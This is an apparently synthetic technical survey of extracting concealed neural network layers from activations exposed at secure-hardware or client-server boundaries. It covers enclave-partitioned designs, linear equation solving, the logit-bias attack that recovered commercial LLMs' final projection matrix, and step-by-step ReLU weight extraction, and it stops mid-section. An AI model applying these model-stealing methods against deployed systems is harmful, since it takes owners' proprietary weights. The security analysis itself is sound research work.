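# Recovering hidden layers from activations exposed at the secure-hardware boundary

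## What crosses the boundary and what counts as recovering a layer

Hidden-layer recovery means reconstructing a concealed part of a neural network from the numbers that pass between that part and the rest. The problem arises when a company runs a proprietary model on a machine it does not control, such as a customer's phone. Whoever controls the machine can copy everything in its ordinary memory. Designers therefore place a few layers or secret operations in a trusted execution environment (TEE, or enclave), a hardware-isolated area whose code and memory the device's owner and operating system cannot read. The rest of the model runs outside the TEE, where computing is faster. The hidden part is called the shielded segment, and the interface through which data enters and leaves it is called the boundary. In many designs, the model's intermediate results cross that boundary, and those results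 depend on the hidden weights.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes one layer as the function f(a) = g(Aa + B). The layer multiplies an input vector a by a matrix A of learned numbers called weights, adds a vector B of biases, and applies a fixed non-linear function g. The result, called the layer's activation, is the input to the next layer. Each row of A, together with its bias, is one neuron.

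The attack literature most often uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as g. ReLU computes max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input. The last layer produces logits, the raw scores for each class or token, which a further step turns into probabilities.

The weights are the part of a model most worth hiding, and multiplying by them makes up most of the computation. This is also the part of the model that an enclave is worst at running. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) measured the image classifier VGG16 on a single processor thread and found that the non-linear steps took about 1.5% of the computation. Nearly all the rest was multiplication by weights. Language models are similar, although their attention mechanism adds products between tokens that involve no stored weights.

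### Why models are divided

Phones mostly use Arm TrustZone, which splits the processor into a Normal world for the usual operating system and apps and a Trusted world for a much smaller set of programs. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), software in the non-secure state cannot access secure memory. Intel's equivalent on desktop and server chips is SGX. An SGX enclave can also produce a signature over its own code, which lets a model owner check remotely that the right program is running before sending it the weights.

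Both started out with very little memory. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) used a phone-like development board with 16 MiB of secure memory, 14 of them for the application. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone, gives an example setup of 32 MB, which developers can change. They rarely have much to gain by doing so. TrustZone protects only contiguous stretches of physical memory, which are hard to find on a running system, so manufacturers usually reserve them at startup, and no other program can then use them.

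Early SGX machines typically reserved 128 MB of memory, of which enclaves could use about 93 to 96 MB, according to Intel's *Unable to Find the Size of Enclave Page Cache (EPC)*. VGG16 needs about 550 MB. Intel's servers no longer have that limit. Intel's *What Technology Change Enables 1 Terabyte (TB) Enclave Page Cache (EPC) Size* gives the old maximum as 256 MB and the new one, starting with the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors, as 512 GB per processor, though some later chips support only 64 or 128 GB. Older papers that cite lack of memory as the reason for dividing a model are out of date on this point, at least for servers.

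Speed is the more lasting reason to divide a model. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that putting a whole model in an enclave can make it up to 50 times slower, because the enclave runs on the main processor and has no graphics chip. Nvidia sells GPUs with their own confidential mode, but according to the paper, one of these, the H100, cost more than 15 times as much as a consumer RTX 4090 in June 2024. Divided models are therefore proposed mainly for phones and ordinary graphics cards.

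Nearly all of this work assumes that the enclave itself is secure, but physical and side-channel attacks can breach it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that did so by inserting a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots.

### Three ways to divide a model

In the diagram below, double bars enclose whatever the attacker cannot read.

```
Whole layers in the TEE
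  input → layers 1 to l → ‖ layers l+1 to L ‖ → answer

Keys and non-linear steps in the TEE, repeated at every layer
  ‖ mask ‖ → GPU multiplies matrices → ‖ unmask, non-linear step ‖

Client and server
  client's first blocks → ‖ server's remaining blocks ‖ → answer
```

DarkneTZ is the standard example of running whole layers in a TEE. The ordinary operating system runs layers 1 to l and writes the last activation to a buffer in shared memory. A program in TrustZone reads it, runs layers l+1 to L, normalizes the result and returns it through shared memory. Mo and colleagues built this on real hardware and found that hiding only the last layer added about 3% to the processor time of an inference. Filling the secure memory with layers could make a single run take ten times as long, though they attribute much of that to starting the trusted program afresh.

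They wanted to stop membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. With the output layer hidden, the attack they tested did no better than guessing. They did not test whether someone could rebuild the hidden layers. Later researchers did rebuild them, by training replacements.

The hidden layers can be at the start, middle or end of the network. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) classifies published designs using a toy network of two convolutions, each followed by a ReLU. Some designs hide the first convolution and its ReLU, some hide the last pair, and some hide consecutive layers in the middle. Others hide only the largest weights and the ReLUs, or keep only the ReLUs inside the secure hardware and run every convolution outside it in obfuscated form.

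Disguised convolutions belong to the second division, which goes back to Slalom. Take an activation x, written as a row, and a weight matrix W. Before any request arrives, the enclave draws a random vector r and computes u = rW. When x arrives, the enclave sends the GPU the masked vector x + r. The GPU returns

(x + r)W = xW + rW = xW + u,

and the enclave subtracts u, applies the non-linear step and moves on to the next layer. Tramèr and Boneh convert all values to integers modulo a prime and use each r once, so x + r carries no information about x. On real SGX hardware this ran 4 to 11 times faster than keeping everything in the enclave. It also moved more than 50 MB across the boundary for every VGG16 inference.

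Slalom hides the user's data but exposes W to the GPU. To protect the model, later designs disguise W too. The obvious method is to add a random matrix R to W, but the enclave would then have to compute xR to remove its effect, which takes as much computation as xW. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that designers instead use a few disguises that require little computation: shuffling the columns of W, rescaling them, or adding a matrix that is mostly zeros or has low rank. The enclave keeps the key to the disguise and performs the non-linear steps. Designs also differ in how they mask activations. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, compare several systems. In one of them, Soter, the GPU receives the true activation, and the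 only secret is a number that multiplies the layer.

The third division needs no secure hardware, because the hidden part is on somebody else's computer. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models. The client runs the first few transformer blocks and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest and returns the answer. The owner keeps most of the weights on the server.

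In a variant of this setup, the client runs both the first and last layers. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a local graphics card runs layers 0, 1, 30 and 31 of the 32-layer model Mistral 7B, and a cloud machine runs the 28 in between. If the two parties also train the model together, this is called split learning, and gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) cross the boundary in the opposite direction from the activations.

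A language model can also run entirely inside TrustZone, without being divided, as in *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3-8B, stored at 8 bits per weight, needs about 8 GB, which is too much to reserve permanently on a phone with at most 24 GB. TZ-LLM therefore takes memory from the ordinary system when a request arrives and secures it piece by piece, loading and decrypting later layers while earlier ones compute. The model can also use the device's neural processor, through a small driver inside the enclave that takes turns with the ordinary driver. Without the neural processor, reading a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds.

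When the whole model runs in secure hardware, its inner activations stay in secure memory, so an attacker sees only the prompt and the final output. On a development board, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to arrive than in a comparable unprotected setup, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. These figures weaken the case for dividing a model between secure and ordinary hardware on phones, though so far they come from a prototype on one type of chip.

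### What the attacker sees and controls

Let h be the function that the shielded segment computes, so that an input x produces an output y = h(x). The pair (x, y) is called a boundary pair. An attacker with output-only access records y but never sees x. An attacker with known-input access sees both x and y, for whatever inputs the system happens to process. An attacker with chosen-input access also chooses x. A segment that returns h(x) for any x it receives is called an oracle.

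DarkneTZ's layout gives the phone's owner known-input access because x is in the shared buffer and y comes back through shared memory. Choosing x is a little harder. The owner can feed the model different pictures, but this yields only vectors that the open layers can produce. After a ReLU layer, for example, no entry of x is negative. Someone who controls the operating system can in principle overwrite the buffer with any vector, unless the enclave checks what it receives.

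Hiding the first layers can leave an attacker with much less access. Mo and colleagues describe an earlier design by Gu and colleagues that put the first layers in an SGX enclave on a cloud server and sent them encrypted user data. The server's operator sees only the enclave's outputs, so it has output-only access unless it signs up as a user and sends its own inputs.

Masked designs are harder to classify because the attacker can record a lot of traffic without getting any usable pairs. If every mask is fresh, x + r is noise to the GPU's owner. If the design leaves activations unmasked, the owner sees the true inputs but only disguised weights and products. Published threat models also differ in what the attacker may do. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who follows the protocol and records everything, including the same weights under different keys. Saini and colleagues also allow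 the attacker to alter the traffic, which amounts to choosing the inputs to the enclave's unmasking step. Some designs try to detect such changes. Slalom, for example, runs a randomized check on the products the GPU returns, which takes little compute.

In a client-server split the level depends on which side is attacking. The client computes x itself and can send anything, so it has chosen-input access to the server's blocks. In the basic arrangement it gets back only the final answer. In the Mistral example it gets back the full activation after layer 29. The server, for its part, sees what the client's blocks put out and never what went in, so it has output-only access to them. (The server in Fan and Wang's study already knows all the weights and is after the client's text, which is a separate problem.)

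The form of y matters as much as the level of access. A label-only answer gives the winning class without scores, which with 1,000 classes is at most about 10 bits of information per call. One activation vector in Mistral 7B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Not all of those bits provide new information about the weights, but the gap explains why Li and colleagues define success for a partitioned model as leaving the attacker no better off than if the whole model were hidden and returned only labels.

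### Counting queries

An attack's query budget is the number of boundary pairs or calls it may use, and these two counts can differ widely. Medical questions in one of Fan and Wang's datasets average about 112 tokens, each with its own activation vector. If the hidden part is a single matrix applied to each token separately, a question of that length yields about 112 boundary pairs. If the hidden part contains attention, each output also depends on other tokens, so the same question is better treated as one large pair.

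Li and colleagues allow their attacker fewer queries than 1% of the size of the training set, and Zhou and colleagues typically do the same. For a training set of 50,000 images, that means fewer than 500 queries. Li and colleagues say that attackers who see only labels from a fully hidden model usually need tens of thousands.

No query budget is enough to extract every network. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input can have. For 8-bit pixels and k = 10, this is about 10^24 queries. The networks output zero almost everywhere, and an attacker has to find the tiny region where the output is nonzero. Trained networks need not behave this way, and practical attacks rely on them not doing so.

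### What counts as a copy

Jagielski and colleagues also describe the goals an attacker might have. The most demanding is exact extraction, a copy with the same architecture and weights. Functionally equivalent recovery requires only that the copy give the same output as the original on every input. Fidelity, or agreement, is the share of inputs from a chosen distribution on which the two models give the same label. Task accuracy is how often the copy's labels are correct, whether or not they match the original's.

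The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose the original and the copy are each right on 90% of test images. If they make their mistakes on different images, they agree on only 80%. That may not matter to a thief who wants a working product, but it matters to someone who wants to use the copy to design inputs that fool the original, because the copy has to share the original's mistakes.

A replacement model trained to imitate the shielded segment is normally optimized for agreement or accuracy, with no guarantee that its weights match the segment's. Even the attacker may be unable to tell how good the copy is. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known. A claim of equivalence must therefore rest on the logic of the recovery method or on comparing outputs for a large sample of inputs,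 which is weaker evidence.

### Why the weights are not unique

Exact extraction from inputs and outputs alone is impossible for a whole ReLU network, and two neurons are enough to show why. Consider

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 5·ReLU(4 − x).

At x = 1 this gives 3·1 + 5·3 = 18. Listing the second neuron first changes the order of the rows in the weight matrix and leaves the sum alone. Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

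f(x) = 0.3·ReLU(20x − 10) + 5·ReLU(4 − x).

At x = 1 this is 0.3·10 + 15, which is 18 again. The two formulas agree at every other x too, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. A negative c would not work, since it would turn the neuron on where it used to be off.

In both versions, the first neuron still switches on at x = 1/2, and the slope of f rises by 6 there (3 times 2, or 0.3 times 20). An input at which a hidden neuron switches is called a critical point. Outputs reveal where a critical point lies and how much the slope changes there, but not how that change divides between the incoming and outgoing weights.

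A hidden layer of n ReLU neurons has n! possible orderings and a free positive scale for each neuron. Some networks have more freedom. A neuron that never switches on can have any outgoing weights, and *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that other extra symmetries also occur outside rare special cases. A claim to have recovered a network's weights from its outputs normally means recovery up to reordering and rescaling.

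Shuffling and rescaling the columns of W, two of the disguises in masked designs that take little compute, use these same symmetries. Each column is a neuron in that notation, so a GPU owner who holds a shuffled W already has every neuron in the layer, but in the wrong order. The key protects only the match between that layer's neurons and the next layer.

Exposed layers on either side of the shielded segment remove much of the freedom. The layer before it fixes the order and scale of the entries in x, and the layer after it does the same for y. The segment is therefore in the same position as a small network with visible inputs and outputs. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) sets the scale factors at a network's input and output to 1 in its rescaling rule, and *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) never permutes the input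 and output layers.

How much a copy's weights can differ from the original's without changing the outputs depends on how much is hidden. If the hidden segment computes y = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, a matching copy can have its middle neurons in a different order and at different scales. If the segment computes only y = ReLU(Wx + b), each neuron's output is visible in its own position and scale, so a copy that matches on all inputs must have the same weights, except for neurons that no input switches on. For a single linear layer, y = Wx + b, functional equivalence and exact recovery are the same thing, provided x varies in every direction. If the open layers only produce vectors in a smaller subspace, the weights that act outside it stay undetermined, but the copy still works on ordinary inputs.

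## Solving for a single linear layer

A single linear layer, y = Wx + b, is the easiest shielded segment to recover. An attacker who sees both x and y can solve linear equations for W and b, which requires one more (x, y) pair than x has entries. Recovery is harder when the attacker sees only y, but in 2024 researchers used outputs alone to recover the last layer of two commercial language models, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

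### Why d + 1 pairs are enough

Suppose x has d entries and y has m. The i-th output is y_i = w_i·x + b_i, where w_i is the i-th row of W. That row and its bias have d + 1 unknowns, and each boundary pair gives one equation, so the attacker needs at least d + 1 pairs. The same pairs work for every row because each includes all m outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and 4,097 suitable pairs determine all of them.

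To solve the equations, take one pair (x₀, y₀) as a reference and subtract it from the others. The bias cancels, leaving y_j − y₀ = W(x_j − x₀). Let D be the square matrix whose columns are the d input differences, and E the matrix whose columns are the matching output differences. Then E = WD, so

W = ED⁻¹ and b = y₀ − Wx₀.

For a small example, let the hidden layer be

```
W = | 2  −1 |      b = |  5 |
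    | 3   4 |          | −2 |
```

and let the attacker record three pairs:

| Input x | Output y |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (6, 5) |
| (2, 1) | (8, 8) |
| (3, 3) | (8, 19) |

Between the first pair and the second, the input changes by (1, 0) and the output by (2, 3), so the first column of W is (2, 3). Between the first pair and the third, the input changes by (2, 2) and the output by (2, 14), so an input change of (1, 1) changes the output by (1, 7). Subtracting the first column from (1, 7) gives the second column, (−1, 4). The bias is (6, 5) − (1, 7) = (5, −2).

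An attacker who can choose the layer's inputs can read W and b from the outputs without solving a system of equations. The attacker sends the zero vector and gets b, then sends a vector with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere and gets b plus the i-th column of W.

### When the activations do not span the space

If the third input is instead (3, 1), the layer returns (10, 11). The attacker still has three pairs, but all three inputs now have 1 as their second entry, so the attacker cannot separate the second column of W from the bias, and more pairs of this kind would not help. For example, a copy whose second column is all zeros and whose bias is (4, 2) fits all three pairs exactly, but at x = (1, 2) the real layer returns (5, 9) and the copy returns (6, 5).

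The observed inputs, each with a 1 added on top, form the columns of a matrix X₁. The input-output pairs determine W and b uniquely if and only if X₁ has rank d + 1, meaning that it has d + 1 linearly independent columns. If the rank is a smaller number r, the attacker can set d + 1 − r numbers freely in each row of the copy without contradicting any observation.

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) proves that inputs drawn uniformly from a cube are linearly independent with probability 1. Real activations may not be. If an open ReLU neuron stays off for every observed input, its entry in x is always zero and the matching column of W stays unknown. The copy is then correct until an input switches that neuron on.

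GPT-2 Small, an open language model whose last hidden activation has 768 entries, has a milder version of the problem. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) examined 10,000 of these activations at the default numerical precision and found only 757 independent directions. At higher precision all 768 appeared, though a dozen or so were much weaker than the rest. An attacker can in principle solve for the weights along a weak direction, but small errors in y cause large errors in those weights.

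### More pairs than unknowns

Attackers therefore usually collect more than d + 1 pairs. With N pairs, let Y be the matrix whose columns are the outputs. Rounding may leave the equations [b W]X₁ = Y without an exact solution, so the attacker looks for the b and W that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. This least-squares solution is

[b W] = Y X₁ᵀ (X₁X₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse exists under the same rank condition as before. The formula returns the true weights if the outputs are exact, and the extra pairs partly average out any rounding error or noise. When the rank is too low, attackers can use a pseudoinverse instead to get a copy that works along the directions they have observed.

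### A private layer on a public encoder

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested this attack on text classifiers made of BERT, a public language model that turns a text into a vector, followed by one private linear layer. The attackers could run BERT themselves to compute the private layer's input for any text, and they queried the full classifier to get the output. The test involved no secure hardware, but if an enclave held only the last layer, the hardware's owner would also know that layer's inputs and outputs.

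The classifiers returned log-probabilities instead of logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an attacker cannot recover the logits themselves. Differences between classes are still linear in x:

log p_i − log p₁ = (w_i − w₁)·x + (b_i − b₁).

Solving for these differences gives a layer that produces the same probabilities as the original on every input. The older, two-class version comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which introduced equation-solving attacks on models with a logistic output. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the same count of d + 1 random queries for these models, which is enough, with high probability, to find a logistic regression's weights and bias.

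The attack used 769 queries to copy a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. The classifier was built on BERT-base, whose hidden vector has 768 entries, and the copy agreed with it on every test input. On a harder task with three classes, full agreement took about twice as many queries as the vector has entries. The core of the attack was 20 lines of code.

The classifiers that were copied perfectly performed poorly. The researchers had frozen BERT while training the last layer so that the layer's inputs stayed known, which limited accuracy to 75% on the first task and 43% on the second, where guessing gets 33%. When they trained BERT along with the last layer, accuracy rose to 91% and 83%. But the public BERT then only approximated the last layer's true inputs, and the copy's agreement with the original fell to 83% and 44%, even with more queries. They recovered some of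 this loss by first training an imitation of the modified BERT and then solving for the last layer on top of it. With larger query budgets, this made the copy more accurate than imitation alone in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, by up to three percentage points.

The owner of a phone with a partitioned model does not have this difficulty. In a layout like DarkneTZ's, the true activation is in shared memory, so the open layers need not match any public model.

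A low score for distillation, which trains a copy on the target's outputs, is weak evidence that a linear head is safe, because an attacker may be able to solve for the head directly. *Gecko* (2026), a design for private inference, combines a public image encoder with a private one-layer head. In its evaluation, a distilled copy with the exact public encoder frozen scored only 55.81% after 6,400 queries, while the target's accuracy was 95.48%. But precise probabilities from that many queries would be enough to solve for the head if it is a linear layer followed by softmax (which turns logits into probabilities), and if the encoder's output has fewer than 6,400 entries and varies in all of them.

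### When only the outputs are visible

Carlini and colleagues worked on the final layer of large language models, which multiplies the last hidden activation x by a matrix W to produce one logit per token. They could send prompts but did not know the x that any prompt produced, so they had output-only access for recovering W.

They used the fact that the layer has far more outputs than inputs. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the hidden activation x has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns of the weight matrix W, so it always lies in a subspace with at most 4,096 dimensions. As a smaller example, suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden activation with two entries, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third logit is then the sum of the first two for every prompt. All the logit vectors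 therefore lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and an observer could find that plane from the logits without seeing x.

To find the subspace, the attacker collects n logit vectors, with n larger than d, as the columns of a matrix Y. Since Y = WX, where the columns of X are the unseen activations, its rank is at most d. Singular value decomposition factors Y into UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in logit space, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ measure how far the data extend in each direction. With exact arithmetic, at most d singular values would be nonzero. In practice the rest are tiny, so the attacker looks for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the number of significant values grew with each new query and levelled off at about 2,048.

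The same calculation yields most of what there is to know about W. Keep the first d columns of U and V. Since YV = UΣ, and Y = WX, it follows that

UΣ = W(XV) = WG, where G = XV.

The attacker can compute UΣ but not G, a d-by-d matrix that depends on the unseen activations. Collecting more logit vectors would not determine G, because Wx = (WG)(G⁻¹x) for any invertible G. A model with final matrix WG whose earlier layers produced G⁻¹x would return the same logits.

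If the attacker can also see x, then X is known and least squares recovers W from Y = WX without ambiguity. An attacker who has already computed WG needs only d linearly independent activations and their logits to work out G.

Output-only recovery also requires the layer to have more outputs than inputs. An image classifier with 1,000 classes and a 4,096-wide last activation does not meet this condition. Its logit vectors can fill the whole 1,000-dimensional space, so the subspace they span provides no information about W. Known-input recovery works for either shape.

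### Narrowing the ambiguity

Transformers normalize the last activation to a nearly fixed length before multiplying by W, which constrains G because a general G would not preserve length. Carlini and colleagues prove that an unknown rotation or reflection must remain in all common architectures, which leaves about d²/2 unknown numbers instead of d². They had no efficient way to narrow G down that far.

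Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta carried out the extra step in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025). Normalized activations lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid's shape shows how W stretches space. The researchers recovered the ellipsoid accurately for a small model with 1 million parameters and width 64.

Describing an ellipsoid in d dimensions takes d(d + 3)/2 coefficients, or about 8.4 million at width 4,096, and each logit vector gives only one equation. "Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature" estimates that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model. By the paper's rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipsoid for the largest of these would also take thousands of years on 64 processors.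 The paper treats this difficulty as useful, because an outsider who cannot find the ellipsoid cannot forge outputs that lie on it.

### Rebuilding logits from a restricted interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned full logit vectors. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a "logit bias" between -100 and 100 to as many as 300 tokens, a feature meant for steering the text.

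The attack used the bias to bring unlikely tokens into view. Let R be the most likely token for some prompt. The attacker adds a large bias B to four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside R. A log-probability is a logit minus a normalizing term, and that term is the same for all five tokens in one answer, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts:

logit_i − logit_R = logprob_i − logprob_R − B.

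If B is 30 and the service returns −1.2 for token i and −14.5 for R, the original logit of i minus that of R was −1.2 + 14.5 − 30 = −16.7. Each call gives four such differences, and repeating the calls across the vocabulary recovers the logit vector up to an additive constant. Finding the width takes fewer calls, because it requires the logits of only slightly more than d tokens.

An attacker can recover the logits even when the log-probabilities are hidden, by raising a token's bias until the model just begins to choose it. The bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. The best variant of this method took 3.7 calls per logit and was accurate to 18 bits, compared with a quarter of a call per logit and 23 bits when log-probabilities were available.

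### What the attack recovered

The researchers first tested six open models, whose widths they could check. Their estimates were exactly right or one too low for every model except GPT-2 Small, for which they got 757 instead of 768. They then tested five commercial models with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed all five widths.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding width | Cost of finding matrix | Error in matrix |
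|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

The error is the root mean square difference between the true weights and the recovered ones, after choosing the G that best aligns them. For the open models it ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006, while a randomly initialized matrix had an error of about 0.02. Choosing G requires the true W, which a real attacker would not have. The low error therefore confirms that the attack found the right subspace, but not that an attacker would have the weights in usable form.

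The matrix is also a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because the argument about subspaces fails at the first non-linear step.

### How the providers responded

According to the researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they built a working attack in November 2023 and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited how users could combine logit bias with log-probabilities in one query, which left the attack possible but, by the researchers' estimate, about ten times more expensive. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

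In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reports that after the change, the bias still affects which token the model picks but no longer alters the returned log-probabilities. An OpenAI help page still describes biases from −100 to 100 on supported models.

Publishing the attack probably sped up the fix only slightly, since other people had found the same leak and reported it at about the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

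A company that sells text can withhold log-probabilities with little effect on most of its customers. Withholding outputs is harder in a partitioned model, because if the layer after the shielded segment runs outside the secure hardware, it needs every entry of y at enough precision to compute with.

### Adding distillation to the recovered layer

Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, tried to turn a recovered projection into a whole working model. They first computed WG from logits, as Carlini and colleagues had. Then they froze it as the last layer of a new model and trained the transformer blocks below it to imitate the target's outputs. The attacker does not need to know G, because the new blocks can learn to produce activations in WG's input coordinates.

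The target was distilGPT-2, an open model with six blocks and about 81 million parameters. The six-block copy had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 7.3% higher than the target's on the dataset used for training, and 7.7% higher on another. Its internal representations were 97.6% similar to the target's. The whole attack took less than 24 hours of GPU time.

The test is very different from a real deployment because it assumes that each answer contains at least d + 1 exact logits, or 769 for a 768-wide model. OpenAI returned only five log-probabilities even before it tightened its interface. The reported budget of under 10,000 queries is also hard to interpret, because the training stage also requires the target's logits for every training prompt.

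The target model's poor quality is a more serious problem. Its perplexity was 1,826, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1,826 tokens. Models of this size normally score in the tens on ordinary English text, so something was probably wrong with the model or the way the researchers measured it, and coming within 7% of its score is not much of an achievement. Every copy in the results used the recovered layer, so there is no way to tell whether stealing it helped. Combining the two methods is reasonable, but this experiment does little to support it.

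### Recovery through current interfaces

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assume an interface closer to what most providers now offer, with no logit bias and a log-probability only for the token the model picks. They fill in a matrix of log-probabilities by sampling up to a million answers to each of thousands of prompts. The prompts are strange strings of characters, chosen because they make the model's next token unpredictable. They keep the tokens that appeared for every retained prompt and analyze the resulting matrix much as Carlini and colleagues did.

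This gives an estimate of the model's width and none of its weights. Across 32 open models, the average error was 23%, and the estimate was exact for four. The method underestimated the width of Llama-3.1-8B, which is 4,096, because even the largest budget produced too few shared tokens. Reaching an error of 30% or less cost 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack and used a median of about 400 billion tokens. At ten cents per million tokens, that approximate width would cost $40,000, compared with $2 for the exact width of babbage in 2024.

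## Extracting a ReLU block from exact numerical outputs

Solving linear equations recovers a single linear layer, but the method fails once the shielded segment contains a hidden ReLU layer, because no single matrix then describes the segment. An attacker who can choose the inputs can still recover the weights if the outputs are precise enough. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) gave the method that most later attacks build on. It treats extraction as a cryptanalysis problem, in which the attacker sends chosen inputs and works out the weights from differences between the outputs.

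Nearly all the attacks in this section ran on ordinary computers, with the attacker's program querying the network directly. One attack extracted weights from a real SGX enclave with the help of a side channel.

### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

As long as no ReLU neuron switches on or off, the network is a chain of matrix multiplications that simplifies to one linear formula, f(x) = Γx + β. When an input change switches a neuron, Γ and β change.

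With two inputs, the critical points of a first-layer neuron form a straight line across the plane. The output is continuous there, but its slope changes abruptly, forming a crease. The crease of a second-layer neuron bends wherever it crosses that of a first-layer neuron. The change in slope across a crease comes only from the neuron that switches, so measuring this change in several directions shows how that neuron weights its inputs.

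### One neuron in numbers

Suppose the hidden segment computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10).

The attacker knows that there are two inputs and two hidden neurons, but none of the numbers. The search for a critical point starts along a line, here the line where x₂ = 1:

| x₁ | −1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x₁, 1) | 10 | 11 | 26 | 33 |

The output rises by 1 per unit of x₁ on the left and by 7 on the right, so some neuron switches in between. The left-hand line, 11 + x₁, and the right-hand line, 5 + 7x₁, meet at x₁ = 1, where both equal 12. A query at (1, 1) returns 12, so the attacker accepts it as a critical point. A different output would mean that several neurons switch in the interval, and the attacker would split the interval and search each half.

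The attacker then takes a small step forwards and backwards from (1, 1), adds the two outputs, subtracts twice the output at (1, 1), and divides by the step size. This gives the change in slope. With steps of 0.1:

| Direction of step | Output after step forwards | Output after step backwards | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 12.7 | 11.9 | 6 |
| x₂ only | 12.1 | 13.1 | 12 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 12.2 | 12.4 | 6 |

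The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10) stays on throughout, so its contributions cancel. This leaves the outgoing weight, 3, times the absolute values of the switching neuron's incoming weights, 2 and 4. The attacker sees only the products, 6 and 12, so the weight on x₂ must be twice as large in absolute value as the weight on x₁. If both weights had the same sign, stepping in x₁ and x₂ together would give 6 + 12 = 18. It gives 6, so the signs are opposite and the weights are in the ratio 1 to −2.

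These ratios are the neuron's signature. The neuron's value is zero at (1, 1), so 1 − 2 + b = 0 and the bias b is 1. The attacker now has x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, which is half the true expression. The missing factor of 2 doesn't matter because the outgoing weight can absorb any positive scale.

The attacker needs the correct sign for the recovered expression. A neuron computing ReLU(−2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) would produce the same changes in slope, but it would be on where the real one is off. To determine the sign, the attacker changes this neuron's value while holding the other neuron's value fixed. The other neuron's signature, found in the same way, is 1 to 1, so raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount does not change its value. The output rises to 13.8 at (1.1, 0.9) but is still 12 at (0.9, 1.1). The recovered expression equals 0.3 at (1.1, 0.9), so it is positive where the output changed, and its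 sign is correct. The output rose by 1.8, so the outgoing weight is 1.8 / 0.3 = 6. Once the attacker knows both hidden neurons, only a linear layer is left to solve.

### Peeling off a layer

In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, computes its outputs for any input, and treats the second layer as the new first layer. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling. Peeling adds several complications.

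A line search finds critical points of neurons in every layer but doesn't show which layer each point belongs to. The attacker computes a signature for each point as if it came from the target layer. Two critical points of the same target-layer neuron give matching signatures, while those from deeper layers should match nothing.

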